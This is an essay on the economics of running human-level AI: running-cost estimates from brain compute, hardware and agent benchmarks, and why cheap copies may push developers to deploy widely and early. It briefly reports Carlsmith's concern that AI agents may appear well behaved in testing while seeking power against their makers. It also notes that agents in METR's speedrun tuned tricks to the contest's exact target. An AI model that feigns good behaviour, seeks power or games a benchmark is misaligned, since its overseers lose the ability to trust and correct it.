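# Whether human-level AI would be very profitable to run, and what that does to the incentive to deploy it widely

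## The argument and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Many writers on the subject expect AGI to cost far less to run than a person earns for the same work. They infer that its owner would have strong commercial reasons to use it on a vast scale, perhaps even where doing so was dangerous.

Suppose that one running copy of such a system costs $3 an hour in chips, electricity and data-centre space, and does work for which an employer pays a person $100 an hour. If the owner can charge the same $100, the copy makes a profit of $97 an hour. Since it doesn't sleep, it can work all 8,760 hours of the year and make about $850,000. The owner can then run the same software on another set of chips and make another $850,000. If buyers still paid $100 an hour with so much work on offer, a million copies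 would cost about $26 billion a year to run and make a profit of about $850 billion. An owner who stopped at one copy, or even a thousand, would forgo most of that profit.

### The terms

An AGI-level system can do nearly all the work a skilled person can do at a computer. The definition excludes physical work, which would also require robots. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and has since joined the AI company Anthropic, used the same standard in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. His system has no body but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar system that can complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.

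Compute is the capacity of computer chips to carry out calculations, which developers buy or rent to train models and to run them. The training cost is the cost of creating a model, and the developer pays it once, however much anyone later uses the model. The running cost, which the industry calls inference cost, is the cost of the chips, electricity and data-centre space used when the trained model does a piece of work. Karnofsky compares the two to what Microsoft spent on developing Windows and what it costs one person to run Windows at home. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025. The two totals are this close only because the running total covers a year of use by every customer.

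A copy is one running instance of a model, doing roughly the work of one person at a time. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 podcast interview, Shulman, an independent researcher who has influenced how people at AI companies picture the future, stresses how easily copies multiply. Every human professional spends years learning, whereas a developer trains a model once and then copies it onto each new machine. The number of copies can understate how much work they do, because software may work faster than people. Amodei expects the computers that trained a model to be able to run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Karnofsky's figure is several hundred million copies for about a year. The two estimates are closer than they look, since a few million instances at Amodei's speeds could do the work of tens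 or hundreds of millions of people, if nothing else slowed them down.

The surplus is the difference between what a piece of work is worth to its buyer and what it costs to produce. In the example it is $97 an hour, but the developer may not get all of it. If competition pushes the price down to $40, the customer keeps $60 of the surplus and the developer keeps $37. If the chip owner then raises the rent so that the developer pays $30 an hour for a copy that still costs only $3 to run, the developer keeps $10.

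Wide deployment means running many copies for many outside users, with permission to act as well as to answer. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) treats deployment as the point where a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence in the world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He adds that this often happens gradually. A developer can make money without deploying widely. In Karnofsky's scenario, the first company to build such a system starts by using copies of it for its own research, trading strategies and inventions, and AI spreads through the rest of the economy later.

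### A cost paid once and a cost paid for every use

Suppose a model cost $10 billion to train, each copy costs $3 an hour to run, and the developer charges $100 an hour for its work. If the developer sells 100 million hours, training adds $100 to the cost of each hour, and the business loses money. If it sells ten billion hours, training adds $1. The developer breaks even at about 103 million hours, or some 12,000 copies working round the clock for a year. A large training bill is therefore a reason to sell a lot of work. The training money is spent whether or not the model runs, so the decision to run one more copy depends only on whether the $100 an hour it would earn exceeds the $3 an hour it would cost.

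Unlike training costs, running costs are variable, so a developer cannot spread them over more users, as Epoch AI points out in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. If an hour of work cost $120 to run and sold for $100, each additional copy would add to the loss, however cheap the training had been. A developer therefore has reason to deploy widely only if the work sells for more than it costs to run, and the training cost then determines how widely it must deploy to make a profit.

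In practice the distinction is less clear, because developers tend to book compute in large blocks in advance. Once training ends, they can use the same chips to run the model. That is how Karnofsky arrives at his several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Long contracts have a similar effect. Shawn Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that Anthropic had signed $630 billion of computing contracts and would have to pay about 70% of that sum whether or not it used the capacity. For such a developer, an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one, so running another copy on it adds almost nothing to the bill.

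### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A copy costs far less to run than a person earns for the same work.
2. The work stays valuable when there is much more of it.
3. The developer keeps a large part of the surplus.
4. The profit grows with the number of copies, and the developer loses it by waiting.
5. The developer does not bear most of the possible harm.

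The conclusion is that developers will deploy AGI-level systems more widely and sooner than is safe.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that there is money to be made. The argument needs premise 4 because a developer that could make the same money next year, or with a tenth as many copies, would have no incentive to hurry or to deploy widely. It needs premise 5 because a developer that would suffer all the harm from a disaster would weigh all of that harm against the profit, and might hold back even if the profit were $850 billion a year.

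The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that systems good enough to sell may still be dangerous. If useful systems were always safe, the same incentives would just spread a good product quickly. Carlsmith supplies this assumption. He worries mainly that developers will find it much easier to build AI agents that look useful and well behaved in testing than agents that will never seek power against their makers' wishes.

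Carlsmith relies on the argument in his chapter on deployment, though he lists profit as one motive among several. He thinks that once testing has shown how useful a system is, people will find it increasingly hard to leave it unused. Karnofsky also relies on the argument, expecting people to make AI systems enormously numerous "because doing so is profitable". In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a 2023 Cold Takes post, he imagines an employee who objects to licensing a much larger model to all the company's existing customers, including military ones. A colleague replies that the disaster to prevent is a competitor reaching the market first. Shulman applies the reasoning more to governments than to companies. He says a country that let AI-run industry expand freely could make "absolutely enormous profits", and he expects that prospect, together with the military advantage, to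 weaken restrictions in other countries.

None of this requires malice. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace describes a client who believes that AI lawyers are slowly disempowering humanity, but still hires one for $100 rather than a human for $10,000 because a single case makes so little difference.

Each premise has its doubters. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, questions whether a copy would be cheap to run. AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks, but the cost of an hour's worth of their work may be rising too, in which case the most capable systems might save their users little. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because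 Ord looks at what existing agents cost, while Byrnes bases his guess on how much computation a human brain does. A developer could face costs like those Ord describes for years before they fell close to Byrnes's figure.

Supply and demand give a reason to doubt the premise that the work stays valuable. Epoch AI argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that deploying AGI on a large scale would massively increase the supply of labour, which, all else equal, pushes wages down. The $100 in the example would fall with them. Byrnes thinks economists have two good rules that contradict each other here. One is that when a population grows, people find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value. The other is that when factories make more of a product, it gets cheaper. AGI would be both labour and a product, so its price at any moment would depend on whether new uses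 for it or new supplies of it were growing faster. Byrnes expects explosive economic growth either way, but whoever sells the copies could still have thin margins.

The main doubt about the developer's share comes from the companies' own record. Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in comfortably more from its models than it spent running them, but not enough to recover its research and development spending.

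In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critic of Karnofsky, writing as a non-specialist, questions whether more copies would mean more profit. The critic doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that the workers would be of much use outside the sectors suited to them. Shulman concedes that, historically, doubling the world's compute has brought only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. He thinks this is because computers have done only a small portion of the economy's tasks, and he expects the ratio to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to replace people across the board. His answer depends on which tasks the word "nearly" leaves out in the definition of an AGI-level system. If the few tasks left to people slow down all the others, extra copies will go on earning less and less.

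Carlsmith, who defends the argument, also gives the best reasons to doubt its premise about harm. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A large enough AI disaster would also harm the executives who caused it, and their families. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first to market without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market keep minimum safety standards high. Carlsmith replies that a single decision to deploy may add very little to the risk, so many developers can each take a chance that looks small to them.

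### Three meanings of "profitable"

People who say that human-level AI would be very profitable may mean that it would earn more per hour than it costs to run, that the company behind it would make money, or that the money would be enough to override caution. Writers often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the others.

Profit per hour of work is the price of an hour less its running cost, which is $97 in the example. A company as a whole is profitable when its revenue exceeds everything it spends, including salaries, training and research on the next model. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates the difference with two firms that both lost a great deal of money. Amazon might buy a CD for $7 or $8 and sell it for $9.95, and its losses came from expanding into new markets. MoviePass lost money on its typical customer, who paid $9.95 for a plan and received more than $9.95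 worth of cinema tickets, which MoviePass bought at full price. AI developers have looked more like Amazon. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 against $2.7 billion in running costs, and still lost about $5 billion overall. According to Tully, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, excluding stock-based pay and some large non-cash charges.

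Whether profit is enough to override caution depends on how the developer's gain from deploying now and widely compares with the harm its decision-makers would suffer or care about, plus whatever the law would make them pay. A profitable company can be more patient than an unprofitable one. A company earning $97 an hour might find that six months of extra testing cost it little, because its customers would still be there afterwards. A company deep in losses and dependent on investors might rush out a product to show that it was growing.

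Profit may not be necessary for wide deployment. Carlsmith's list of reasons to deploy includes prestige, scientific momentum and the wish to cure diseases. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues that many of those racing to build AGI don't want to slow down, some because they don't believe in the risks and others because they are willing to take them.

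The law can also change what a company's directors have to weigh. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This duty lets directors sacrifice some profit for safety, but it does not specify how much.

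## Estimating the running cost from the brain and from hardware

Nobody can measure what a copy of an AGI-level system costs to run until someone builds one. Several estimates start from the human brain, which already does a skilled person's work. Researchers know roughly how much energy the brain uses and how many signals its cells exchange, and these estimates price the hardware needed to match those figures. Others start from an existing AI model and scale up its price or the number of chips it runs on.

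### The brain's electricity bill

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so in an hour it uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 0.2 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman compares this with the pay of skilled Americans, millions of whom earn more than $100 an hour. If a computer as efficient as the brain worked around the clock for a year at $100 an hour, its work would be worth $876,000 and its electricity would cost about $17.50. The cost ratio, which is the running cost of some work divided by what a person would earn for doing it, would be 0.00002.

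Human brains run on 20 watts, so no law of nature prevents a machine from doing as much thinking on the same power. But we can't infer from this when such a machine will exist or what it would cost to make. Shulman mainly uses the argument to estimate how far an economy run by AI could grow before it ran short of energy. If solar panels captured 5 or 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, there would be about a million watts for each person alive, enough for 50,000 machines as efficient as brains.

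Electricity probably won't decide the price of a copy. Steven Byrnes, whose guess that a copy would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run is among the lowest, points out that a chip using 1,000 times as much energy as a brain would add only about $2 an hour. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, draws about 700 watts, or 7 cents' worth of electricity an hour, while renting one costs dollars an hour. The number of chips a copy needs matters more.

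### Pricing the brain's computation

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The method he trusts most starts by counting the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signal a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

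Carlsmith also used the brain's energy supply to look for an upper limit on its computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts can therefore power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second to match the brain at under 10%.

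An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's central figure. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

| Operations per second for one copy | H100s needed at full speed | Cost per hour at full speed | Cost per hour at 30% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $3 | $10 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $300 | $1,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | $3 million | $10 million |

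If the rent were $2 or $5 instead, every cost would change in proportion. A copy is far cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour in the central case, but more expensive at the top of Carlsmith's main range. His numbers therefore make it likely, but not certain, that the argument's first premise is true and a copy costs far less to run than a person earns.

Shulman makes the same comparison with the price of buying a chip. He puts an H100 at about $30,000, which a worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. Spread over five years of continuous use, $30,000 comes to less than 70 cents an hour, though the owner also has to pay for electricity, a building and the rest of the computer.

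The last column of the table matters because chips rarely reach their rated speed. For every token (a word or part of a word) that a language model produces, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. Its arithmetic circuits often sit idle while they wait. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the chips serving Anthropic's Opus models achieve perhaps 40% of what they could deliver. Nesov had earlier assumed 60 to 70%, but that no longer fitted the company's profit margins. At 30%, a copy that needs one chip's worth of arithmetic takes up more than three chips, which raises its cost from $3 to $10.

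### The case for a lower figure, and objections to it

Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ operations a second is a very conservative upper bound for AGI. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do about 8 × 10¹³. If the card costs $2,000, lasts five years and draws 450 watts, it costs about 9 cents an hour to own and run.

One of his reasons is that programmers don't have to copy the brain cell by cell. The brain may represent a thing by switching on a random handful of cells from a giant pool, whereas a program could give it a serial number. He also compares the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He estimates that running GPT-3 twice takes about a tenth of the computation that the brain's language areas do in 0.3 seconds, and he thinks the two achieve vaguely comparable amounts of useful thinking. If he's right, the brain isn't unusually efficient per operation, and a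 computer wouldn't need to match its operations one for one.

A critic in the same discussion objected that a graphics card only reaches these speeds when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, with each cell connected to a tiny fraction of the others. To run a sparse network on a chip built for dense grids, a program has to fill the gaps with zeros and process those too. The critic put the real requirement at about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Memory could also be too slow. A network with 10¹⁴ connections might have to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second, while the card can read about 10¹², so a single copy would need 100 cards, which would cost $9 an hour at 9 cents an hour each.

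The two disagree about whether sparse wiring is part of what makes the brain intelligent or just the way biology had to build it. Byrnes takes the second view, because nerve cells are slow and can each do very little, while a chip has neither limitation. The question remains open because nobody has written the software that would show how much of the wiring is necessary.

Storage raises the cost further if only one copy is running. Another participant counted 68 billion nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each. At one byte per connection, that is 68 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing the network would take 850 of them, which together rent for about $2,550 an hour.

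Shulman answers that many copies can share the chips. A developer can spread one very large model across 1,000 chips and run it thousands of times as often as a brain would. In the example, the 850 chips can do enough arithmetic to run about 850 copies at Carlsmith's central figure, which brings the cost of each back to $3. Sharing also reduces the delay in fetching parameters, because the chips can fetch them once for many copies. It works less well if each copy needs a lot of memory for its own task, and it would fail if every copy had learned different things on the job and so had different parameters. Where sharing works, the first copy is expensive and the next several hundred add almost no cost, so a developer has a reason to run either many copies or none.

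The forum comment *Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?* gives a less optimistic calculation, which assumes that one AGI fills 250 machines, each with 16 chips at $25,000 apiece, for a total of $100 million. If the system does the work of ten exceptionally intelligent people, the chips cost $10 million per person replaced, or about $230 an hour over five years of continuous use. At that rate, the system would pay for itself only in very well-paid work. The calculation also gives each person-equivalent 400 chips, four times as many as the top of Carlsmith's range requires at full speed.

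### Pricing communication instead of arithmetic

Carlsmith warns that computers are often limited by how quickly information reaches their circuits, rather than by arithmetic. AI Impacts' 2015 *Costs of human-level hardware* instead based its cost estimate on how fast the brain's parts communicate, using a supercomputer measure that counts how many links in a large network a machine can follow in a second. AI Impacts put the brain at 18 trillion to 640 trillion links a second. The capacity to follow one billion links a second cost about 26 cents an hour at the time, so matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

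AI Impacts expected the price to fall tenfold every four years. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 560 in eleven years, to roughly $8 to $300 an hour in 2026. That is close to the upper half of the range from arithmetic, although the method is quite different.

The agreement depends heavily on how fast communication became cheaper. AI Impacts inferred that rate from the price of arithmetic, which had fallen at about the same rate for 25 years, rather than from a long record of communication prices. If communication had become cheaper only half as fast, the range for 2026 would be about $200 to $7,200 an hour, and copies would cost more than nearly all the people they might replace.

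In 2015, the price of computing gave little guidance about what human-level AI would cost to run. AI Impacts used estimates of the brain's computation that ran from about 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, which put the cost anywhere from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. Carlsmith's later work narrowed the range a great deal, mostly by giving reasons to doubt the highest figures.

### Scaling up the price of an existing model

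In a 2023 forum exchange about how soon AGI might arrive, one participant estimated the running cost from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, rather than from the brain. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the participant supposed that a human-level successor would cost tens of billions, or about 300 times as much. If the running cost rose by the same factor, the price per 1,000 tokens would go from GPT-4's 6 cents to $18.

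The participant converted this into an hourly rate by treating the model's output as a stream of thought and comparing it with human speech. People speak at about 130 words a minute, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, so an hour of speech comes to 10,400 tokens. At $18 per 1,000 tokens, that costs $187. At that rate, a copy would be cheaper than a chief executive or an elite professional but more expensive than most other workers.

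A reply pointed out that running costs rise more slowly than training costs, because training costs depend on both the size of the model and the amount of data it learns from, while running costs depend only on its size. Under the scaling rules developers were using, a budget 300 times larger would pay for about 20 times as much data and a model about 15 times as large. The reply therefore put the cost at about $15 an hour. Dividing $187 by 20 gives just over $9, but the estimate is too rough for the difference to matter. The first participant accepted the correction.

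Both figures are based on OpenAI's prices, which may have been well above its costs. On the other hand, they assume the model produces no more words than a person could speak in the same time. A model that had to write ten times as much to itself before reaching the same answer would cost $150 an hour. According to the reply, developers might also reach human-level performance sooner by letting a smaller model do far more computation per task, which could make the first systems hundreds of times more expensive to run. The reply described this as unlikely to deter the laboratories, since an engineer who worked 10 or 100 times faster than a person would be worth far more to them than one who worked at normal speed.

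### How many copies one training run could support

The chips that trained a model can also run it, so the size of the training run gives a rough idea of how many copies a developer could start with. Suppose that training took 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips could run about 11,600 copies, provided they ran the model as efficiently as they trained it. Working around the clock, these copies would put in as many hours as about 51,000 people who each worked 2,000 hours a year. The chips could run 1.16 million copies at the low end of Carlsmith's range for the computation each copy needs, and 116 at the high end.

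A training run of 10²⁶ operations is realistic for 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released during the year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN. Nesov suspects that the largest models used more. Other developers may also need more for the same result, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

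Karnofsky expected several hundred million copies. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 300 million copies would use about 10³¹ operations in a year, 100,000 times as many as the training run above. His figure therefore requires a far larger training run, copies that each use far less computation, or a combination of the two. The difference matters for the argument about profit because 11,600 copies, each making the $97 an hour of the opening example, would make about $10 billion a year, less than Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

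The estimated number of copies rises again if it is based on the computation an existing model uses rather than what a brain might use. Nesov guesses that recent Opus models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes about two operations, so a token takes about 9 × 10¹¹ operations. A copy writing ten tokens a second, more than three times the speed of speech, would need about 10¹³ operations a second, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The chips from the 10²⁶ run could support about 1.3 million such copies. This estimate makes Amodei's expectation of millions of instances much easier to reach than Carlsmith's central figure does. But each copy would replace a person only if ten tokens a second were enough to do that person's job.

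A developer could also run copies on chips it didn't use for training. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute. A company whose copies earned more per chip than other users could outbid them for the rest, until the limited supply of chips drove up the rent. The same chips may also come to support more work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

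### What the software has to be able to do

All these figures are prices for computation. They give the price of a skilled person's work only if the software uses computation as well as a brain does. Carlsmith says his estimate holds "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". The estimate from GPT-4 also depends on the assumption that a model 300 times as expensive to train would think as well as a person at the speed of speech.

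Software can be much better than the brain at particular tasks. Shulman's example is arithmetic, which people called computers were employed to do until machines could do the work of millions of them for almost nothing. He expects that some other tasks will need only a thousandth of the brain's computation, while some hard ones may justify models larger than a brain. The cost ratio would then vary enormously between tasks, and most of the cost of a job that mixed them could come from a few difficult steps.

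The first AGI-level systems may run software that is less efficient than the brain. Developers can reach human-level performance with an inefficient program, making up for some of its weaknesses by letting it try several approaches or check its answers repeatedly. If that took 100 times as much computation as a brain uses, the central estimate of $3 an hour would become $300, and hiring a person would be cheaper for most jobs.

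## What AI agents cost today for an hour of human work

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and looking things up. Agents already finish some jobs that take people hours, so researchers can compare the cost of running them with what people are paid, instead of guessing the cost from how much computation the brain does. An agent that uses $6 of computing on a job an engineer would charge $120 for has a cost ratio of 0.05.

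The ratio may differ between short tasks and long ones. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. A task's length is how long it typically takes a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, but it fails at half of such tasks.

Time horizons in METR's tests grew from a few seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to a few hours by late 2025. Whether agents became better value over that time depends on how fast the cost per task grew. Ord points out that if agents could do tasks three times as long each year, and each task cost three times as much, the cost of an hour's worth of human work would stay the same. If the cost per task grew fivefold each year instead, agents would become worse value even as their horizons grew.

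### Ord's hourly costs

METR's headline results don't show how much it costs to reach a given horizon, because METR gives each model a large enough budget for its performance to level off, and sometimes many times more. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's tests of GPT-5 that shows the horizon each model reached at different budgets. The chart's line for a human engineer is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves all flatten out, so beyond some point extra money barely lengthens the horizon.

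Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as its budget for a task divided by the horizon it reaches on that budget. The model's sweet spot is the budget at which this hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, but beyond it the gain is less than 10% and the hourly cost rises. Ord's saturation point comes where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He concedes that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves of horizon against budget visibly flatten, and it is closer than the sweet spot to what METR's headline figures measure.

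A human engineer on the chart costs $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Costs rose steeply beyond those points. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would still fail half the time. A task of that length would need a budget of $525, while an engineer would do it for $180.

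Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, though the correlation was weak. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He compared the best agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than practical. If he is right, METR's trend partly reflects spending that few customers would match, and practical use will fall further behind it.

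Ord warned against relying on the cost figures for OpenAI's models, because METR had estimated them from the price of o1, an earlier model, and the true costs could be several times lower. He also had few models to compare, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which would most directly test whether hourly cost is rising.

### Woodruff's reanalysis

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a LessWrong post by Anders Cairns Woodruff (2026), uses METR's records of individual tasks to compare the cost of AI and human work. Woodruff estimated each run's cost from the number of tokens it used and divided that by what a person would have cost. Recent models typically cost about 3% as much as a person on the tasks they completed whose length was within about a quarter of their horizon. At Ord's $120 an hour, that is $3.60 for each hour of human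 work. The cost ratio showed no upward trend over successive models, even as their horizons grew from minutes to hours.

Woodruff also tested how much progress would slow if buyers refused to spend more than a small fraction of the human price. An engineer at $120 an hour would charge $480 for a four-hour task, so a cap of 1/32 would allow an agent $15. A model's affordable horizon is the longest task it has at least a 50% chance of completing within the cap. Woodruff estimated that chance by multiplying the chance that the model would complete a task of a given length by the chance that a completed task would come in under the cap. Since 2024, affordable horizons have doubled about every three months, whether the cap was a quarter, an eighth or 1/32 of the human price. Horizons without any cap grew at almost the same rate.

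Woodruff traces the disagreement with Ord to the way METR's chart works. For each budget on the chart, METR counts a run as a failure if it spent that much without finishing. It then estimates the horizon from successes and failures on tasks of every length. An agent with a horizon of about two hours also completes some tasks that take people four hours or more, and those successes raise its estimated horizon. They are also among its most expensive, so the agent reaches its full horizon only on a budget large enough to pay for them. Woodruff argues that when Ord divides that large budget by the shorter horizon, he is in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours.

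Suppose an agent usually costs $2 for each hour of human work it does, but one difficult four-hour task costs $40. If the agent's horizon reaches 1.6 hours only once it completes that task, the budget has to be $40. Ord's method then divides $40 by 1.6 hours and gives a cost of $25 an hour, even though the agent does most of its work for $2 an hour.

GPT-5's records show the same pattern. The model completed tasks that take people one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. Beyond $10, most of the growth in its horizon came from tasks that take people four to 16 hours. Woodruff applied a simplified version of Ord's method to several models and got costs of $5 to $59 an hour. These were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of the tasks that the models had completed near their horizons. The error varies so much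 between models that it could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

Woodruff's 3% counts only successful runs, so it can understate what a buyer pays. If half of all runs fail and failures cost as much as successes, the buyer pays for two runs per success, and 3% becomes 6%. When Woodruff included failed runs, the ratio rose for o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but changed little for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. This doesn't settle the matter, because the cost of a failed run doesn't show what success would have cost. Success might have taken ten times the money, or been impossible at any price. Among completed tasks, longer ones had lower cost ratios, probably because the agents completed only the long tasks that happened to be cheap.

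The 3% figure is also less certain than the lack of a trend. Woodruff had to estimate most of the bills from total token counts and list prices, and developers may have trained their models on tasks like METR's. Either problem could shift every model's ratio without creating a trend.

Woodruff's figure is the better guide to what agents cost because it is closer to what a buyer ends up paying, and profit depends on that amount. Ord's is closer to the spending limit a buyer would have to approve before knowing which tasks would prove expensive, but the buyer can stop a run that costs too much. However, METR's tasks come with a way to score whether a run succeeded, while most employers would have to pay someone to check.

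### The budget at which people become the better buy

Some work can always be improved further. An engineer who makes a program 1% faster can look for another 1%, so a pass-or-fail test is of little use for measuring how well an agent does such work. In *Expenditure Horizon*, published in July 2026, METR proposed giving an agent and a person the same budget and comparing how much each improves the result. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones, and the agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which they do equally well.

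METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements. These had taken about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every other recent improvement, then raised those estimates because the model's figures were too low for the six improvements METR could check. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost of each 1% stayed surprisingly steady during the contest, although METR expected good ideas to become harder to find.

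METR then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including rent for 32 chips to run experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR summarises the range for all six as $0 to $3,000.

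These results depend heavily on the price of human labour. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% speed-up cost people only $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. But it doubts that a cheaper set-up would change the horizons much, because the agents' progress had nearly levelled off.

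Not all of the speed-up was useful, either. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but rejected several tricks that worked only because the agents had tuned them to the contest's exact target.

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it ten times does not give a buyer ten times the benefit. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but none are left for a second run. A person is slower but can reach higher. METR's agents spent much of their effort adjusting settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution.

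So a low cost ratio on some tasks doesn't mean that a buyer can replace a whole job at that ratio. The $3,300 is small compared with the human labour that went into the contest, which METR estimates at about $250,000. METR expects agents eventually to match people at any budget, leaving no expenditure horizon to measure. An AGI-level system would presumably have reached that point for nearly all computer work. Both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 now have more capable successors, and METR's result doesn't cover them.

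### Old abilities get cheaper while new ones start expensive

Ord's analysis included only models that were among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this doesn't show how quickly an ability gets cheaper once some model has it. Costs fall because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones and teach models to reach an answer in fewer words, and because chips and the software that runs on them improve.

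Epoch AI illustrated this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. From all its evidence, Epoch AI estimated that costs fall very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that cost $50,000 when an AI system first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

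*The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, September 2026), a more careful study, found an even faster decline. The cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a system that cost $300 an hour to run would cost about $23 an hour after one year and less than $2 after two.

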